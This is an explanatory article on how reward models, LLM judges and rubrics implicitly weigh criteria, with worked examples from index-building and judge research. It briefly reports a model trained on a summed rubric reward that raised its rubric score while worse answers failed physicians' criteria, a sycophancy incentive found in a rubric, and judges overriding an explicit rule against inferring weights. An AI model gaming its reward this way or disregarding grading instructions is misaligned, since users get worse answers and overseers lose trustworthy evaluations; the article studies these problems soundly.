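# Recovering the implicit trade-off weights of reward models and evaluation rubrics

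## What does it mean for a grader to weigh one criterion against another?

Developers of language models rely on automatic graders to decide which responses are good. A grader is anything that scores or compares responses: a reward model, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or a written rubric with its scoring rule. A response has many qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness, politeness and brevity, and most graders reduce them to one number or one verdict. Doing so sets an exchange rate between the qualities, even if nobody wrote it down. For example, a grader that picks a thorough answer with a small error over a thin answer with no errors has traded accuracy for completeness. Recovering a grader's implicit trade-off weights means working out these rates from its scores and choices, and comparing them with what its designers said they wanted.

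### Reward models, judges and rubrics

A reward model is a language model that developers have modified to output a number instead of text. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they usually do this by adding a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single score. They then train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another AI system has marked the better one, so that it learns to score that response higher.

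The finished reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied the method systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and described its two common formats, in which the judge either compares two answers or scores one. They found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. Their prompt for comparing answers lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors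 to consider, but does not specify how much each should count.

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, with or without numerical weights. The word comes from education, where teachers have long used two kinds. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for rubric grading, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce a single overall score, from analytic rubrics, which split the assessment into criteria that the grader scores independently. An analytic rubric still needs a way to combine the criterion scores into an overall score.

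### Two ways to reach a total

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit from implicit aggregation. In explicit aggregation, a judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one rating.

In their explicit version, each check returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a mistake to avoid). The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

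Those numbers specify trade-offs that the labels don't. A response that misses one Essential criterion loses exactly as much as a response that misses one Important and one Optional criterion, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. The formula makes this trade-off explicit, though someone who saw only the word "Essential" might not have expected it.

In the implicit version, the judge sees the criteria and their labels and rates the response from 1 to 10. It is given no formula for combining the criteria, so the trade-offs between them are never stated. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest results overall from this version, and noted that fixed weighted sums give more control but can be brittle. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer the implicit version, even though it hides the trade-offs. *Judging the Judges* (2026) still uses this method, training a model on whole-rubric ratings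 from two judges, each on a 1–5 scale.

An explicit formula can still weigh criteria badly. If it sums the scores, a response can lose points on a vital criterion and earn them back on easy ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers used a reward of this kind to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions. Its score for covering rubric items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. An LLM judge, not clinicians, scored the responses. The sum explains only part of the fall, because grouping the same criteria and requiring a response to meet every one in a group recovered only about a third of the loss.

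### The linear rule and the trade-off rate

The weighted sum is the simplest explicit rule, and most attempts to describe a grader's priorities start from it:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are a response's scores on each criterion, w₁ to wₖ are the weights, and R is the overall score. For example, a toy grader might score accuracy, completeness and politeness from 0 to 10 and weight them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

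| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 8 | 7 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 6 | 8 |
| Politeness | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Overall score | | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Response B scores one point lower than Response A on accuracy, which lowers its total by 0.6. It scores two points higher on completeness, which raises its total by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The two responses therefore have equal totals, so for this grader two points of completeness make up for one lost point of accuracy.

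That figure is the trade-off rate, the amount of one criterion that makes up for losing one unit of another. In a linear rule, losing one unit of criterion i lowers R by wᵢ and each added unit of criterion j raises it by wⱼ, so making up the loss takes wᵢ/wⱼ units of j. For the toy grader, making up for one lost unit of accuracy takes 0.6/0.3 = 2 units of completeness or 0.6/0.1 = 6 units of politeness. A linear rule makes the strong assumption that these rates are the same at every level of every criterion, which may not be true of a real grader.

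Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change their ratios or the ranking of responses. Weights of 6, 3 and 1, for example, would give every response ten times its old score. However, a weight means little without the scale of the score it multiplies. If the designers had scored politeness from 0 to 100, they would need a weight of 0.01 to get the same behaviour, and anyone reading only the list of weights would think that politeness hardly counted.

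Even when the score on each criterion is fixed, the weights can decide which answer wins. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer meets two that the other fails. If the criteria on options and cost have weights of 0.35 each and the criteria on choosing and brevity have weights of 0.15 each, the fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the short answer wins by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so it does not determine a winner, and any judge that picks one has used a trade-off that the rubric does not specify.

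Giving criteria equal weights still sets a trade-off rate, with one unit on any criterion offsetting one unit on any other. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a response that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one under equal weights because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing.

### When the grader only chooses

Many graders report a preference between two responses and no score for either. The usual way to connect choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the basis for training most reward models. It gives the probability of choosing Response A over Response B as

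P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The probability P that a person prefers one response to another is modelled as the logistic function of the first response's score minus the second's. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers train a reward model to give a high probability to the choices people actually made, by minimising the average of −log P over those choices.

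If the scores also follow the linear rule, the difference R(A) − R(B) is a weighted sum of the differences on each criterion:

R(A) − R(B) = w₁(x₁ᴬ − x₁ᴮ) + … + wₖ(xₖᴬ − xₖᴮ)

If two responses tie on a criterion, that criterion doesn't affect the difference in their scores. Suppose one response is a point more accurate than another and a point less complete. The toy grader's scores differ by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and under the model the more accurate response has a 57% chance of being chosen. With weights of 6, 3 and 1, the difference is 3 and the chance rises to 95%. The trade-off rate between accuracy and completeness is 2 in both cases. In a model of choices, the ratios of the weights represent the grader's priorities, and their overall size represents how consistently the grader acts on them.

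The Bradley–Terry model and the linear rule are separate assumptions. Bradley–Terry relates scores to choices. It doesn't describe how a neural network turns a text into a score, and training a reward model doesn't require that score to be a weighted sum of accuracy, completeness and politeness. Investigators add the linear rule to describe the score in terms that people recognise.

### Three things called "weight"

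The stated weight is the importance that the designers wrote down for a criterion, such as the 0.6 for accuracy. The trade-off rate describes how the grader behaves. If a judge given those instructions lets one point of completeness make up for one point of accuracy, its rate is 1, whatever the stated weights are. Influence is the share of the variation in overall scores that a criterion accounts for in a given set of responses. If every response in a batch is perfectly accurate, accuracy accounts for none of the variation, even if the grader would punish an error severely. These three measures can differ in ordinary use. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad responses by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another, so that equal stated weights yield unequal contributions to the total.

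An investigator gets a fitted weight from data, which is the coefficient a criterion receives when criterion scores are used to predict overall scores or choices. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted such weights for 21 LLM judges in *JudgeProfile*. They asked each judge to compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and separately to pick an overall winner. They then used a logistic model to predict the winner from the attribute comparisons.

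The design made it possible to separate what a judge perceives from what it prioritizes. In one case, 19 judges compared two answers about a home workout. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful. Yet the judges split 8 to 11 on which answer was better. Since they largely agreed on the answers' qualities, the obvious remaining explanation for the split is that they weighted those qualities differently.

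Cao and colleagues caution that their weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. Their fitted models predicted about 82% of choices correctly, which is good for a summary but leaves nearly one in five unexplained. Even a perfect fit would not show that the judge uses these weights internally, because a network with no internal quantity corresponding to politeness could still choose exactly as if politeness made up a tenth of the total.

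### Why anyone wants the weights

A reward model trained on preferences usually has no written record of how it weighs criteria. Its training labels show which response people preferred, but as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes, such a label does not record which qualities decided the choice or how much each one counted. The model learns a set of priorities from many thousands of these labels.

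Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into a rubric of 329 items. They had language models score and rank responses, then fitted a weighted sum of 89 of the items to the rankings. By inspecting the list of weights, they found an incentive for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which they could then correct before training. When they raised the reward for fulfilling requests, the models they trained became more helpful but also more harmful.

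Another problem is that an LLM judge may not follow its instructions. Pan and colleagues tested this by telling six open-weight judges which of two responses was better on each of five criteria, so the judges did not have to assess the responses themselves. The judges were instructed to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and the prompt forbade inferring weights or using a majority vote. On 1,345 pairs where each response was better on at least one criterion, the judges still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a judge picked the same response in both presentation orders, and it was always the response that was better on more criteria, which is what a grader with equal weights would pick.

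Not every judge fails this way. The researchers counted 2 violations in 9,720 judgments from three models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Reasoning helps a judge follow a rule it has, but it cannot supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. The reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the premise behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts when it had the full responses and a rubric that did not specify the trade-offs.

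Sometimes graders used explicit weights that the data didn't record. Rao and Callison-Burch worked with 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had marked against 27 criteria. The data included the marks but not how many points each criterion was worth. A least-squares fit of the marks to the criteria produced weights close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions it accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. This is close to the easiest case of the problem, because the criteria were known, each was either met or not met, and the near-whole weights suggest that the assistants had been adding up points.

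## Why can a criterion's influence differ from its stated weight?

A criterion can account for much more or much less of the variation in overall scores than its stated weight suggests, even when designers publish their formula and the grader follows it exactly. This is because its influence also depends on how widely the responses differ on that criterion, and on whether responses that do well on it tend to do well on the others. Psychologists who combined test scores, and statisticians who built indices of national development or university quality, encountered this problem long before anyone graded language models.

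*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a common way of choosing weights for such an index. Each expert divides 100 tokens among the variables, giving more to the more important ones. Both the experts and the index's readers take the resulting weights as measures of importance. In a weighted sum, however, the ratio of two weights is only the rate at which one variable trades off against the other. It doesn't determine how much each variable contributes to the differences between the universities or countries in the ranking.

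### The dean's index

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dean evaluating faculty members on publications, teaching, and administrative work. She considers all three equally important, so she averages the scores, giving each a weight of 1/3.

Suppose the three scores are unrelated but publications vary far more than the others. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 7, while teaching and administration each have a variance of 1. Each criterion adds its squared weight times its variance to the variance of the overall score, so publications add 7/9 and the others add 1/9 each. Publications therefore have seven times the influence of teaching under equal weights. (The preprint has 1/63 in place of 1/9, which is a misprint.)

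The dean can solve this by standardising the scores. Subtracting each criterion's mean and dividing by its standard deviation makes every variance equal 1. Index builders more often rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, which equalises the ranges but not the variances. Rubrics that score every criterion from 1 to 5 have the same weakness, because a judge may use the whole scale for one criterion and give almost every response a 4 on another.

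Standardising the scores doesn't remove the correlations between them. Suppose all three scores now have a variance of 1 and publications are still uncorrelated with the other two, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The variance of the overall score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.7)/9 = 4.4/9. The 1.4 in the numerator comes from the correlation between teaching and administration, so it can't be attributed to either alone. Measures of influence differ mainly in how they treat this shared part.

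### Three measures of influence

Stanley and Wang introduced the effective weight in two reviews of weighting methods, published in 1968 and 1970. For criterion i with stated weight wᵢ and criterion score xᵢ, in an overall score y, it is

eᵢ = cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / var(y)

The covariance in the numerator is large when the points a response earns on the criterion rise and fall with its overall score. Since the terms wᵢxᵢ add up to y, the effective weights add up to 1. For the dean, the effective weights are 1/4.4 = 0.227 for publications and 1.7/4.4 = 0.386 for each of the other criteria.

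Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

Sᵢ = var(E[y | xᵢ]) / var(y)

To calculate Sᵢ for teaching, we group the faculty by teaching score, find the average overall score in each group, and divide the variance of those averages by the variance of all the overall scores. This is the fraction by which the variance of the overall scores would fall, on average, if everyone had the same teaching score. When the group averages lie on a straight line, as they do in the dean's example, Sᵢ equals the squared correlation between the criterion and the overall score. It is 0.227 for publications and 1.7²/4.4 = 0.657 for both teaching and administration. The three values add up to 1.54, which is more than 1 because the variation that teaching and administration share is counted in full for both.

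Another approach comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. An analyst predicts the overall score from the criteria, adding them one at a time, and records how much each one adds to the share of variance explained. That amount depends on the order in which the criteria enter, so the analyst averages it over all possible orders. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold used this idea in 1980. In the dean's index, teaching adds 0.657 if it enters before administration but only 0.116 if it enters after, and the average is 0.386.

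| | Publications | Teaching | Administration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Effective weight | 0.227 | 0.386 | 0.386 | 1 |
| Correlation ratio | 0.227 | 0.657 | 0.657 | 1.54 |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 0.227 | 0.386 | 0.386 | 1 |

All three measures put publications last. The effective weights and Shapley shares match here only because teaching and administration have identical roles, and the measures can disagree widely when one criterion works against another. Suppose a grader adds a completeness score to a brevity score, and in some batch brevity falls by exactly 1 point for every 2-point rise in completeness. Longer responses then get higher totals, so brevity's covariance with the total is negative. The effective weights are 2 for completeness and −1 for brevity. The correlation ratio is 1 for both, since either score determines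 the total, and the Shapley shares are 0.5 each.

Paruolo and colleagues object to effective weights because they can be negative, and a portion of the variance can't be. They also point out that covariance misses nonlinear relationships, which the correlation ratio picks up. But the correlation ratio omits the negative sign, which shows that the responses with the highest overall scores tend to do badly on brevity, even though the formula rewards it.

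The Shapley approach can also give different answers, depending on which quantity the analyst divides. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) divides the variance of a sum among its parts, defining the worth of any group of parts as the variance of that group's sum. The paper proves that each part's Shapley value is its covariance with the total. Dividing this covariance by var(y) gives the effective weight. The paper applies the result to investment risk, where a negative share makes sense because an asset that offsets the others' losses reduces the risk of the whole portfolio.

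The measures also differ on criteria that the formula ignores. If the dean based the overall score on teaching alone, administration would have an effective weight of zero but still have a correlation ratio of 0.49 and a Shapley share of explained variance of 0.245, because people who teach well also tend to do more administration. The effective weight is therefore the safer choice for determining what the formula uses, since the other two measures also reflect how a criterion is related to the others.

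### Evidence from published indices

Paruolo and colleagues calculated correlation ratios for six published indices. One was the 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare living conditions between countries. In that index, life expectancy had a weight of 1/3 and a correlation ratio of 0.80, adult literacy 2/9 and 0.78, school enrolment 1/9 and 0.81, and income 1/3 and 0.84. Enrolment had a third of income's weight but almost the same influence, because countries that do well on one of these indicators usually do well on the rest. They described the weights in such a case as "little more than cosmetic."

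In the 2008 Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking, the teacher-student ratio and citations per faculty member each had a weight of 0.20, but their correlation ratios were 0.21 and 0.38. Employers' opinions had a weight of only 0.10 and a correlation ratio of 0.54. The largest mismatch was in the Sustainable Society Index, where two of the five components, use of resources and sustainable world, each had a weight of 2/7. Holding the resources component fixed would remove about two-thirds of the variance in the index, while holding the other fixed would remove less than a tenth. Some of the index's components have strong negative correlations, so countries that score high on one tend to score low on another.

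The 2010 version of the Human Development Index did not have this problem. It gave equal weights to health, education and income, and their influence was also nearly equal, with correlation ratios of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90. This is because the three components have similar variances and similar correlations with one another.

These comparisons are harder to interpret when the stated weights are unequal. Paruolo and colleagues compared ratios of weights with ratios of influence, but, as they acknowledge, influence depends on the square of the weight. For example, two uncorrelated criteria with equal variances and weights of 0.4 and 0.2 have a trade-off rate of 2 and an influence ratio of 4. Some of the gap they report would therefore appear even in data with no correlations. This can't explain the gap in the Sustainable Society Index, where the two components had the same weight.

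### When no sensible weights give the intended influence

A developer who discovers such a mismatch might try to work backwards and choose weights that produce the intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues call this the inverse problem, and they solved it for the case where the relationships are linear. Let Σ be the table of variances and covariances between the criteria. The covariances of the criteria with the overall score are then Σw, where w is the list of weights. To fix the relative influence of the criteria, the developer needs these covariances to be in the proportions of a target list g, whose entries are the square roots of the intended influence, multiplied by each criterion's standard deviation. The solution is

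w = Σ⁻¹g / (sum of the entries of Σ⁻¹g)

Only one set of weights that adds up to 1 satisfies this. For the dean, equal influence requires weights of about 0.46 for publications and 0.27 for each of the others, which she could easily adopt. But if she wants administration to have a quarter of the influence of publications or teaching, the formula gives weights of 0.53 for publications, 0.68 for teaching and −0.21 for administration, so she would have to deduct points for administrative work. This is because administration has a correlation of 0.7 with teaching. Even with a weight of zero, its squared correlation with the overall score is 0.49 times that of teaching, and only a negative weight can bring it down to a quarter.

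The researchers looked for weights that would give each component its stated importance in the five indices that use a weighted sum. Four of the indices needed at least one negative weight. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, but its solution looks odd because the two components meant to be equally important would need weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

For a grader, a negative weight on a desirable quality is worse than the mismatch it corrects. The dean's corrected index would give office hours the influence she wanted across the faculty as a whole, but it would penalize every faculty member for holding more of them. If two members were otherwise identical, the one who held more office hours would rank lower.

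### When the judge separates some criteria more sharply

LLM judges add another complication because a rubric's weight multiplies the judge's score, while the designer usually cares whether the response really meets the criterion. Fan and colleagues studied the resulting effect, which they called reward gain imbalance.

Let Yₖ be 1 if a response truly meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and let Dₖ be the judge's score. The reward gain Δₖ is the average score of responses that meet the criterion minus the average score of responses that don't. Any score can then be written as

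Dₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + rₖ

where aₖ is the average score of responses that fail the criterion and rₖ is what remains, which averages zero in both groups. Multiplying by the weight wₖ shows that meeting the criterion raises the expected overall score by wₖΔₖ. The stated weight has its face value only if the gain is 1.

For example, a rubric might give weights of 0.5 each to whether a response cites a source and whether its explanation suits a beginner. On the first criterion, the judge's average score is 0.95 for responses that cite a source and 0.05 for those that don't, a difference of 0.9. On the second, the averages are 0.65 for responses that suit a beginner and 0.35 for those that don't, a difference of 0.3. Citing a source therefore adds 0.45 to the expected overall score, three times the 0.15 added by suiting a beginner, even though the two criteria have equal weights.

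Unequal gains change the trade-off rate between criteria when the criteria are measured by whether responses truly meet them. In the dean's problem, by contrast, correlation between teaching and administration changes their influence but leaves the trade-off rate between them at 1. Fan and colleagues found that gains vary in practice. With Mistral-7B as the judge, on a dataset that records which criteria each response truly meets, the gains had a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of about 0.35 when the judge's scores were probabilities between 0 and 1.

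Subtracting aₖ from each score and dividing by Δₖ gives every criterion a gain of 1, but this correction made the overall scores less accurate. The researchers applied it using the true labels, which a working grader wouldn't have. They measured accuracy as how often the overall scores put a whole group of responses in the right order, defined by the number of criteria each response met. Accuracy fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. For a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.89% to 79.14%, and by 15 percentage points on a second dataset.

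Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the leftover term rₖ. Fan and colleagues say this explains part of the fall, but they don't measure how much. Suppose the judge's scores typically stray by 0.15 from their average on both criteria in the example. After the correction, they stray by 0.17 on citing a source and by 0.5 on suiting a beginner. Suiting a beginner, which the judge had more trouble assessing, now adds more noise to the total. This suggests that a low gain can help by limiting the noise from a criterion the judge can't assess reliably.

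Unequal gains also cause ordering errors. Mistral-7B's original scores correctly ordered 99.00% of pairs when the gains favoured the better response, but 86.44% when the gains favoured the worse one. Capping extreme scores on each criterion worked better than equalising the gains, and put 77.22% of groups in the right order.

They also tested whether the dataset's official weights improved on equal weights. The official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. The correct order in this test came from the same weights, which should have given them an advantage. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights raised accuracy in four, lowered it in four and made no difference in two. Every change was smaller than two percentage points, and the two largest improvements came when the researchers reduced the judge's scores to yes or no. So a rubric's weights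 can correctly state its priorities and still fail to improve the ranking when applied to a judge's uneven scores.

### Counting the same quality more than once

Rubric writers can also change a trade-off rate by describing one quality in several criteria. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours scores lower under equal weights than a less informative answer whose recommendation meets three overlapping criteria.

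If a rubric has five criteria weighted 0.2 each, and three of them reward a clear recommendation in slightly different words, the recommendation is worth 0.6, though no single criterion shows this. A response that meets both of the other criteria but makes no recommendation scores 0.4, so it loses to one that makes a clear recommendation and meets neither. The overlapping criteria's share of influence can exceed even their combined weight. If the correlation between teaching and administration in the dean's index rose from 0.7 to 1, the two would measure the same thing, and together they would have two-thirds of the stated weight but account for 80% of the variance.

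Correlations alone can't show whether a rubric counts one quality twice or contains two separate qualities that usually occur together. Someone has to read the criteria to find out, and the answer affects what to do next. Duplicates should be merged or share a single weight. If good teaching and willingness to do administration are separate virtues, a person who has both arguably deserves credit for both. (Overlap also makes weights harder to estimate from data, which is a separate difficulty.)

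Some rubric designers limit repeated credit by giving each category a fixed share of the total weight. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) graded spreadsheets against 129 criteria in 12 categories. They gave each criterion a base weight of 12, 5, 2 or 1 according to its importance, then divided each category's share among its criteria in proportion to these base weights. Formatting has 36 criteria and 9.5% of the total weight, while accuracy has 3 criteria and 19%. If all criteria counted equally, formatting would have 28% and accuracy about 2%. The fixed shares keep a long list of formatting checks from outweighing accuracy, but two overlapping criteria can still take more of their category's share than one would.

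The same rubric shows that a criterion can have less influence than its stated weight suggests when it is easy to meet. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%. Points that every agent earns raise all scores equally, so they don't affect the ranking. The designers identified nine criteria that the input file already largely satisfies and multiplied their base weights by 0.35, because they expected these criteria to reveal little about an agent's skill. These criteria would have had little influence on the ranking even at full weight, so the discount mainly reduces the penalty for an agent that breaks something the input file had right.

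### Should influence match the stated weight?

Paruolo and colleagues treat a gap between weights and influence as a defect in an index, which is fair when the index presents its weights as measures of importance. They recommend that developers stop describing weights as importance and publish a measure of influence alongside them. A grader's weights and influence don't always need to match, however, because a criterion's influence depends on the set of responses being graded, even when its trade-off rates stay the same.

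A grader might give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and completeness a weight of 0.3, with the two scores uncorrelated. If both scores have a standard deviation of 2 across a weak model's responses, accuracy accounts for 80% of the variance in overall scores. A stronger model rarely makes mistakes, so the standard deviation of its accuracy scores is only 0.5. If the standard deviation of its completeness scores is still 2, accuracy accounts for 20% of the variance, even though the grader's weights and its trade-off rate of 2 have not changed.

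To give accuracy twice the influence of completeness in the stronger model's batch, the designers would have to raise the weight ratio from 2 to about 5.7. If they kept adjusting the ratio this way during training, the penalty for a factual error would grow as errors became rarer. That might help separate responses that are nearly all accurate, but the designers would be giving up any fixed view of how bad an error is compared with an omission.

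The right target therefore depends on what the designers meant by their weights. If they meant that one factual error is as bad as two missing points, they stated a trade-off rate and should preserve it, even if accuracy has almost no influence on a given batch. If the dean promised that publications would decide a third of the differences between this year's candidates for promotion, she made a claim about influence within that group. She has to check it there and say which measure she is using, because teaching's influence in her index is 0.386 by one measure and 0.657 by another.

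People affected by a grader can also confuse a criterion's influence with its weight. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a faculty member who complains that research has become dispensable, because teaching has almost three times the influence of publications. The complaint correctly describes what separates the faculty's scores, but it is misleading as advice on what to work on, because improving either score by one standard deviation while the others stay the same raises the overall score by the same amount. Working on teaching would raise the overall score more only if it also improved administration, and the correlation doesn't show whether it would.

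Measuring influence is useful even when designers care only about trade-off rates, because an unexpectedly low value can indicate a fault. An accuracy criterion may have little influence because nearly every response is accurate, in which case nothing needs fixing, or because the judge gives accurate and inaccurate responses similar scores. Designers can distinguish these cases by checking a sample of responses by hand. If accuracy varies but the judge's scores barely change, they need a clearer criterion or a better judge before they reconsider the weight.

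## How are weights estimated from scores and choices?

When a grader has no published formula, investigators can estimate its weights by regression. These fitted weights depend on the grader's priorities and on which criteria the investigator lists, who scores them, and in what units.

### Choosing and scoring the criteria

The first step is to list the criteria. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used 13 qualities, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and added response length. It recommends criteria that are diverse enough to cover what people care about but overlap little. The list can include faults, which should receive negative coefficients, but it shouldn't include a criterion that restates the overall judgment. One of the paper's 13 qualities is helpfulness, which is also what the preferences in its data were about,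 so a large coefficient on it explains little.

The next step is to score each response on each criterion, separately from the overall verdict. If a language model gives both in response to one prompt, it may produce criterion scores that fit the verdict. Go and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each criterion, and Cao and colleagues used a separate request for each attribute. Cao and colleagues also showed each pair of responses in both orders and recorded a difference only when the judge named the same response both times.

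Criterion scores can be amounts or just directions. A direction is +1 if Response A has more of a quality, −1 if Response B has more, and 0 if neither clearly does. A weight fitted to directions measures the value of being ahead on a criterion, whatever the margin. Such weights can show that a judge values being more correct over being shorter, but the investigator needs amounts to estimate how much shorter a response must be to make up for an error.

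### The two regressions

If the grader gives overall scores, the investigator fits a linear regression:

Rₙ = b + w₁x₁ₙ + … + wₖxₖₙ + eₙ

This is the linear rule for response n, where b is a constant and eₙ is the error, the part of the score that the criteria don't predict. Least squares finds the b and weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

If the grader only chooses between responses, the investigator fits a logistic regression, which combines the Bradley–Terry model with the linear rule:

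P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ)))

Each d is Response A's score on a criterion minus Response B's. The fit finds the weights and b that give the highest probability to the grader's choices. If Response A is always shown first, b measures any preference for the first position.

Suppose a logistic regression gives coefficients of 1.2 per accuracy point and 0.4 per 100 words, with b equal to zero. One accuracy point is then worth 1.2/0.4 = 3 units of 100 words, or 300 words. A response that is one point more accurate but 400 words shorter than the alternative gains 1.2 and loses 1.6, for a net difference of −0.4. Its probability of winning is 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or about 0.40.

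The accuracy coefficient is three times the length coefficient only because the investigator measured length in hundreds of words. Investigators often avoid such arbitrary units by standardising the criteria, so that each coefficient is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in its criterion.

| | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1.2 per point | 0.4 per 100 words |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 points | 300 words |
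| Standardised coefficient | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Length now has twice the weight of accuracy, although the grader's behaviour hasn't changed. The standardised coefficients depend on how widely these particular responses vary, so they are closer to a measure of influence. The trade-off rate is still 300 words per point, and a reader can recover it by dividing each standardised coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, but only if the standard deviations are reported.

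### Regularising and checking the fit

A regression with many criteria can fit accidents in the data. Regularisation limits this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. In the common version called ridge regression, the fit minimises

(sum of squared errors) + γ(w₁² + … + wₖ²)

where a larger γ pulls the coefficients closer to zero. Investigators usually choose γ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the training data, predicting the rest, and keeping the value that predicts best. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, used this method to predict human scores and choices from an LLM judge's output. Their inputs were the judge's own score and a numerical representation of its written explanation, so their coefficients correct a judge's scores without revealing how it weighs named criteria.

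The penalty can distort trade-off rates if the investigator doesn't standardise the criteria first. Suppose a linear regression on 1,000 responses has uncorrelated criteria, a γ of 100, and true coefficients of 1.2 per accuracy point and 0.4 per 100 words of length. In these original units, the penalty shrinks the accuracy coefficient to 0.86 but barely changes the length coefficient, because accuracy has a much smaller variance. One accuracy point then seems to be worth about 217 words instead of 300. With standardised criteria, both coefficients shrink by 9% and the rate stays at 300.

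The investigator then tests the fitted weights on data that weren't used to estimate them. Poor predictions can mean that the list lacks an important criterion, that the linear rule is wrong, or that the grader is inconsistent. Having the grader judge the same items twice helps show whether inconsistency is the cause, because a model can't be expected to predict the grader's verdicts much more accurately than the grader reproduces them.

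The last check is whether the weights are repeatable, because a model can predict well even when its weights are unreliable. The investigator splits the data into random halves, fits the weights on each half, and correlates the two lists. Because each fit uses only half the data, this correlation, r, understates how repeatable the full fit would be. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this. For example, a correlation of 0.837 between halves becomes 0.911.

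Go and colleagues tested whether models trained on different data predict similar scores. They trained two models on separate sets of 10,000 pairs, used one to select the best of up to 256 responses, and compared the scores that both models gave the selected response. Scores from the models with 14 coefficients agreed much more closely than scores from two ordinary reward models, and became consistent with only about 500 training pairs. This doesn't show that the two models learned similar coefficients, because different weights can give nearly the same scores when criteria are correlated (see the next section).

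### From clinical judgment to preference data

Psychologists called this method policy capturing and used it on people long before anyone applied it to language models. It grew out of the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century. In this model, a person judges something they can't observe directly, such as a patient's illness, from imperfect cues such as test results. One regression predicts the truth from the cues to show how much weight each cue should get, and a second predicts the person's judgments from the same cues to show how much weight the person gives each one.

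In 1960, Paul Hoffman argued in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* that a regression can reproduce a clinician's judgments without describing how the clinician thinks. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where a paramorph has the same chemical composition as another mineral but a different crystal structure. Hoffman also proposed measuring each cue's relative weight by multiplying its standardised coefficient by its correlation with the judgment, then dividing by the share of variance the regression explains. When the linear rule fits perfectly, this equals the effective weight described in the previous section.

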